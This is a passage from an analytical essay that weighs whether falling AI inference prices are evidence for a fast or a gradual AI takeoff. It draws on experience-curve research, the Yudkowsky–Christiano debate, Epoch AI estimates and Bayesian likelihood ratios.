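Farmer and Lafond found that shocks are larger for technologies whose costs fall faster, and fitted two curves to this relationship. Extended to a 13-fold yearly fall, the curves give a K (the typical size of the shocks) of about 1 or about 2. This goes far beyond their data, because AI's fall is three times as steep in logarithms as any they studied. But even with the smaller K and three years of data, the standard error for next year's price is about 1.15 in logarithms, or a factor of 3.2, so any fall between 4-fold and 41-fold would be within one standard error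 of the forecast. Epoch AI's figure should be steadier because it averages many tests and scores, but a jump from 13-fold to 30-fold in one year would still be weak evidence that anything fundamental had changed.

Time may not drive the fall, either. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time the total amount ever produced doubles. Farmer and Lafond describe a 2013 comparison by Nagy and colleagues in which this rule and a steady fall over time predicted costs about equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) based its Wright's law forecasts on the amounts that companies went on to produce, but their errors were still highly correlated with those of forecasts that assumed a steady fall over time.

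The distinction matters if prices start falling faster. Suppose AI use has been growing tenfold a year and starts to grow 30-fold a year. Under Wright's law, ordinary learning from experience would be enough to make prices fall faster too. Someone looking for signs of a research feedback loop would have to rule out this explanation first.

### The reply that AI can do its own research

People who expect a fast takeoff can say that none of these technologies could do its own research. Batteries don't design better batteries, and computers help design chips but haven't replaced the engineers.

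Yudkowsky used a similar argument against extrapolating Moore's law. In Astral Codex Ten's account, he imagines minds that run a million times as fast as a person's and do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It would be odd if they still needed eighteen months to produce the next generation of chips, since the pace of the old trend depended on who was doing the research.

Christiano replies that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, so progress should speed up gradually. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops have thresholds. In a nuclear chain reaction, if each neutron leads to 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it keeps growing. AI software has a comparable threshold at r = 1, though in the standard model the first few doublings take similar lengths of time on either side of it.

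The reply is a good reason to distrust historical analogies, and perhaps to start well above 30 percent, but it does little to raise the likelihood ratio. A higher ratio would require prices to behave differently depending on whether a fast takeoff was coming, and the timing suggests they haven't so far. AI was already getting cheaper very quickly in 2023 and 2024, when it did little AI research. Cunningham and colleagues found little clear evidence that AI made researchers more productive even in early 2025. So the research loop can't have caused most of the fall.

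Prices could still be indirect evidence about how the loop will behave later. If people achieved large efficiency gains with little extra effort, improvements are probably easy to find, and AIs doing research might find them quickly too. But this argument is about r, which a forecaster can't estimate from the price alone.

### Price falls as evidence for a gradual takeoff

Falling prices may fit a gradual takeoff better than a fast one. Christiano's main argument is that before anyone builds something remarkable, somebody can usually build a slightly worse version. If so, companies should be competing to sell many useful AI systems of increasing ability long before the most powerful ones arrive. Prices would fall steadily as rivals caught up with each new level of ability.

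The market looks a lot like this. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their prices within six weeks in summer 2026. It also cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024.

Christiano also expected investment on this scale to make sudden jumps rarer. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the program that leapt ahead of all earlier Go software, Christiano replied that there had been too little interest in the problem for anyone to fill in the intermediate steps. He expected fewer such surprises if investors put hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars into AI. Investment has now reached that scale. According to *Is Compute the New Oil?*, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone plan to spend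 more than $700 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and their equipment.

In a fast takeoff of the kind Yudkowsky describes, weaker systems might be of limited use until one developer found the missing ingredient, and that developer might never sell its best system. Steep, steady price falls would therefore be somewhat less likely than before a gradual takeoff. Suppose the chance of a tenfold yearly fall is 80 percent before a fast takeoff, 95 percent before a gradual one and 20 percent if AI stalls. With the same starting beliefs as before, seeing such a fall raises the chance of a fast takeoff from 30 to 35 percent and that of a gradual one from 40 to 56 percent. For someone who had already ruled out a stall, the same evidence lowers the chance of a fast takeoff from 43 to 39 percent.

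Quick imitation is weaker evidence for a gradual takeoff than it may seem, because price falls don't always come from imitators. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models threaten the leading developers less than people suppose, because those developers' newer models also match older models' performance more cheaply. In Epoch AI's 725-fold example, OpenAI made both the expensive model and the cheap one.

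There can also be many sellers of old abilities but very few developers at the frontier. Hindustan Times cites Epoch AI research showing that the cost of training frontier models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a company that can afford to copy last year's model may be unable to afford to develop next year's.

Even copying frontier models would take time. In October 2026, open-weight models were six to seven months behind the frontier on cybersecurity. Rivals with that delay would keep competing if AI took two years to get from automated research to superintelligence, but if it took ten weeks, they would still be copying a model from before the takeoff when it ended. Imitation would therefore make a takeoff more widely shared only if the takeoff were slow enough for rivals to catch up, and its speed is what is in dispute.

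### Cheap copies on the day human-level AI arrives

A gradual fall in prices could also make a later takeoff faster, because the developer of the first human-level AI could run more copies at once. Suppose a developer's chips can run 10,000 copies of the first AI that can replace a human researcher. If earlier savings had cut the computing power each copy needs to a tenth, the same chips could run 100,000. Research would go ten times as fast if all the copies did useful, different work. If λ, the exponent for duplicated effort, is 0.5, it would go about 3.2 times as fast, and less than that if the copies had to wait for chips to run experiments. Even a threefold speedup could shorten a takeoff from eighteen months to six.

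Only some savings would carry over to a new kind of model. Faster chips and better serving software would probably help it from the first day, but savings from distilling older models would not. The first human-level AI will therefore cost more than the price of old abilities suggests.

More copies would become available after that, but perhaps too late to matter. If the computation needed per task fell by 66 percent in a quarter, matching Roodman and Bye's initial price decline, the developer could run 2.9 times as many copies on the same chips after three months. If efficiency instead rose 3.2-fold a year, as in the MIT study, it could run only 1.3 times as many. Neither gain would make much difference to a takeoff lasting a few weeks, unless AI made efficiency improve faster.

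Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued and human-level AI arrived a year later, 4.6 times as many copies of the same model could run on its first day, so a later arrival could make takeoff faster.

These are the best grounds for a likelihood ratio above 1, because they describe how price falls could cause a fast takeoff even if the falls aren't a symptom of one. But they don't justify a ratio anywhere near 3, because most of the measured fall is in the price of old abilities, and a gradual takeoff would also begin with cheap AI. A ratio between 1 and 1.5 seems reasonable, and much of the upper half of that range reflects the lower chance of a stall.

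### What prices add to direct measurements

Prices matter even less to someone who already knows how capable AI is and how much it speeds up research. Algorithmic progress affects capability and research speed as well as prices, so a forecaster who has measured those two has already counted most of what a price fall could add. Other price changes depend largely on markups, chip shortages and business strategy. For example, someone who already knew Luna's costs and test scores would learn little about takeoff from OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price by 80 percent instead of 40.

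In the running example, suppose direct measurements of research speed have a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the forecast from 30 to 56 percent. If the price fall were independent evidence with a ratio of 1.5, it would raise the forecast to 66 percent. But if the direct measurements already capture most of the same progress, the price fall's ratio might be only 1.05 once they are taken into account, which would raise the forecast to 57 percent.

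Prices are more useful when the direct measurements are secret or disputed, as with METR's redacted evidence from Anthropic, because anyone can buy tokens and run a public test. They also help when a test has become too easy, as ARC-AGI-1 has, because the cost of a near-perfect score can keep falling. Definitions like Davidson's depend on whether AI can do a task profitably, so measuring ability alone is not enough to tell whether they have been met.

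### Price patterns that would separate the hypotheses

It is hard to find an observation that believers in fast takeoff and believers in gradual takeoff would bet on differently. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano and Yudkowsky needed three months after their debate to find one, which was whether AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. Yudkowsky thought this only a little more likely than Christiano did. The overall price trend is a poor candidate for such a bet, but some more specific patterns would be better.

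If AI prices fell at an accelerating rate while markups and chip prices stayed constant, that would suggest that research was becoming more productive. If chip prices changed, the forecaster would have to adjust for them. *Is Compute the New Oil?* reports that Amazon raised the hourly price of renting an H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022, by 15 percent between August and October 2026. Acceleration alone wouldn't show that a takeoff was coming. Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and no takeoff followed.

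The delay between AI reaching a level of performance and that level becoming cheap could also shrink. If the initial 66 percent quarterly price fall slows evenly to 32 percent over two years, as Roodman and Bye's averages suggest, the price of a new level drops to a tenth of its starting value in about seven months and a hundredth in about sixteen. A drop to a tenth in two months for levels first reached in 2027 would be much faster, but it would point towards a fast takeoff mainly if the original developer had cut the costs, since faster copying by rivals would produce the same pattern.

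The cost of a completed research task, including failed attempts and checking, comes closest to the price that matters here. Under either hypothesis it will fall for tasks that AI can already do, so the useful evidence is what happens to the cost of tasks that AI has only just become able to do. If those tasks start out expensive and get cheap slowly, they will hold up research, but if each new kind of task becomes cheap within weeks, very little will. METR's speedrun experiment would be a good starting point because it already has a human baseline, but researchers would have to repeat it with successive generations of models.

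| Price pattern | What it would favour | What else could cause it | Present reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady fall, with rivals matching each new level within months | A gradual, widely shared takeoff | A fast takeoff that hasn't begun | Broadly what has happened: about 13-fold a year on Roodman and Bye's average, with open models six to seven months behind on cybersecurity |
| A fall that speeds up for several years at constant markups and chip prices | A fast takeoff | Rapid growth in AI use or in research staff | Not measured; prices alone show no clear acceleration, and Zhu's index was roughly flat from January to July 2026 |
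| A shrinking delay between first reaching a level and its becoming cheap | A fast takeoff, if the original developer makes the savings | Faster copying by rivals | Not measured; the average delay before a tenfold fall is about seven months |
| A falling cost per completed research task, including tasks AI has only just learned to do | A fast takeoff | A shift towards tasks that are easy to check | Not measured |
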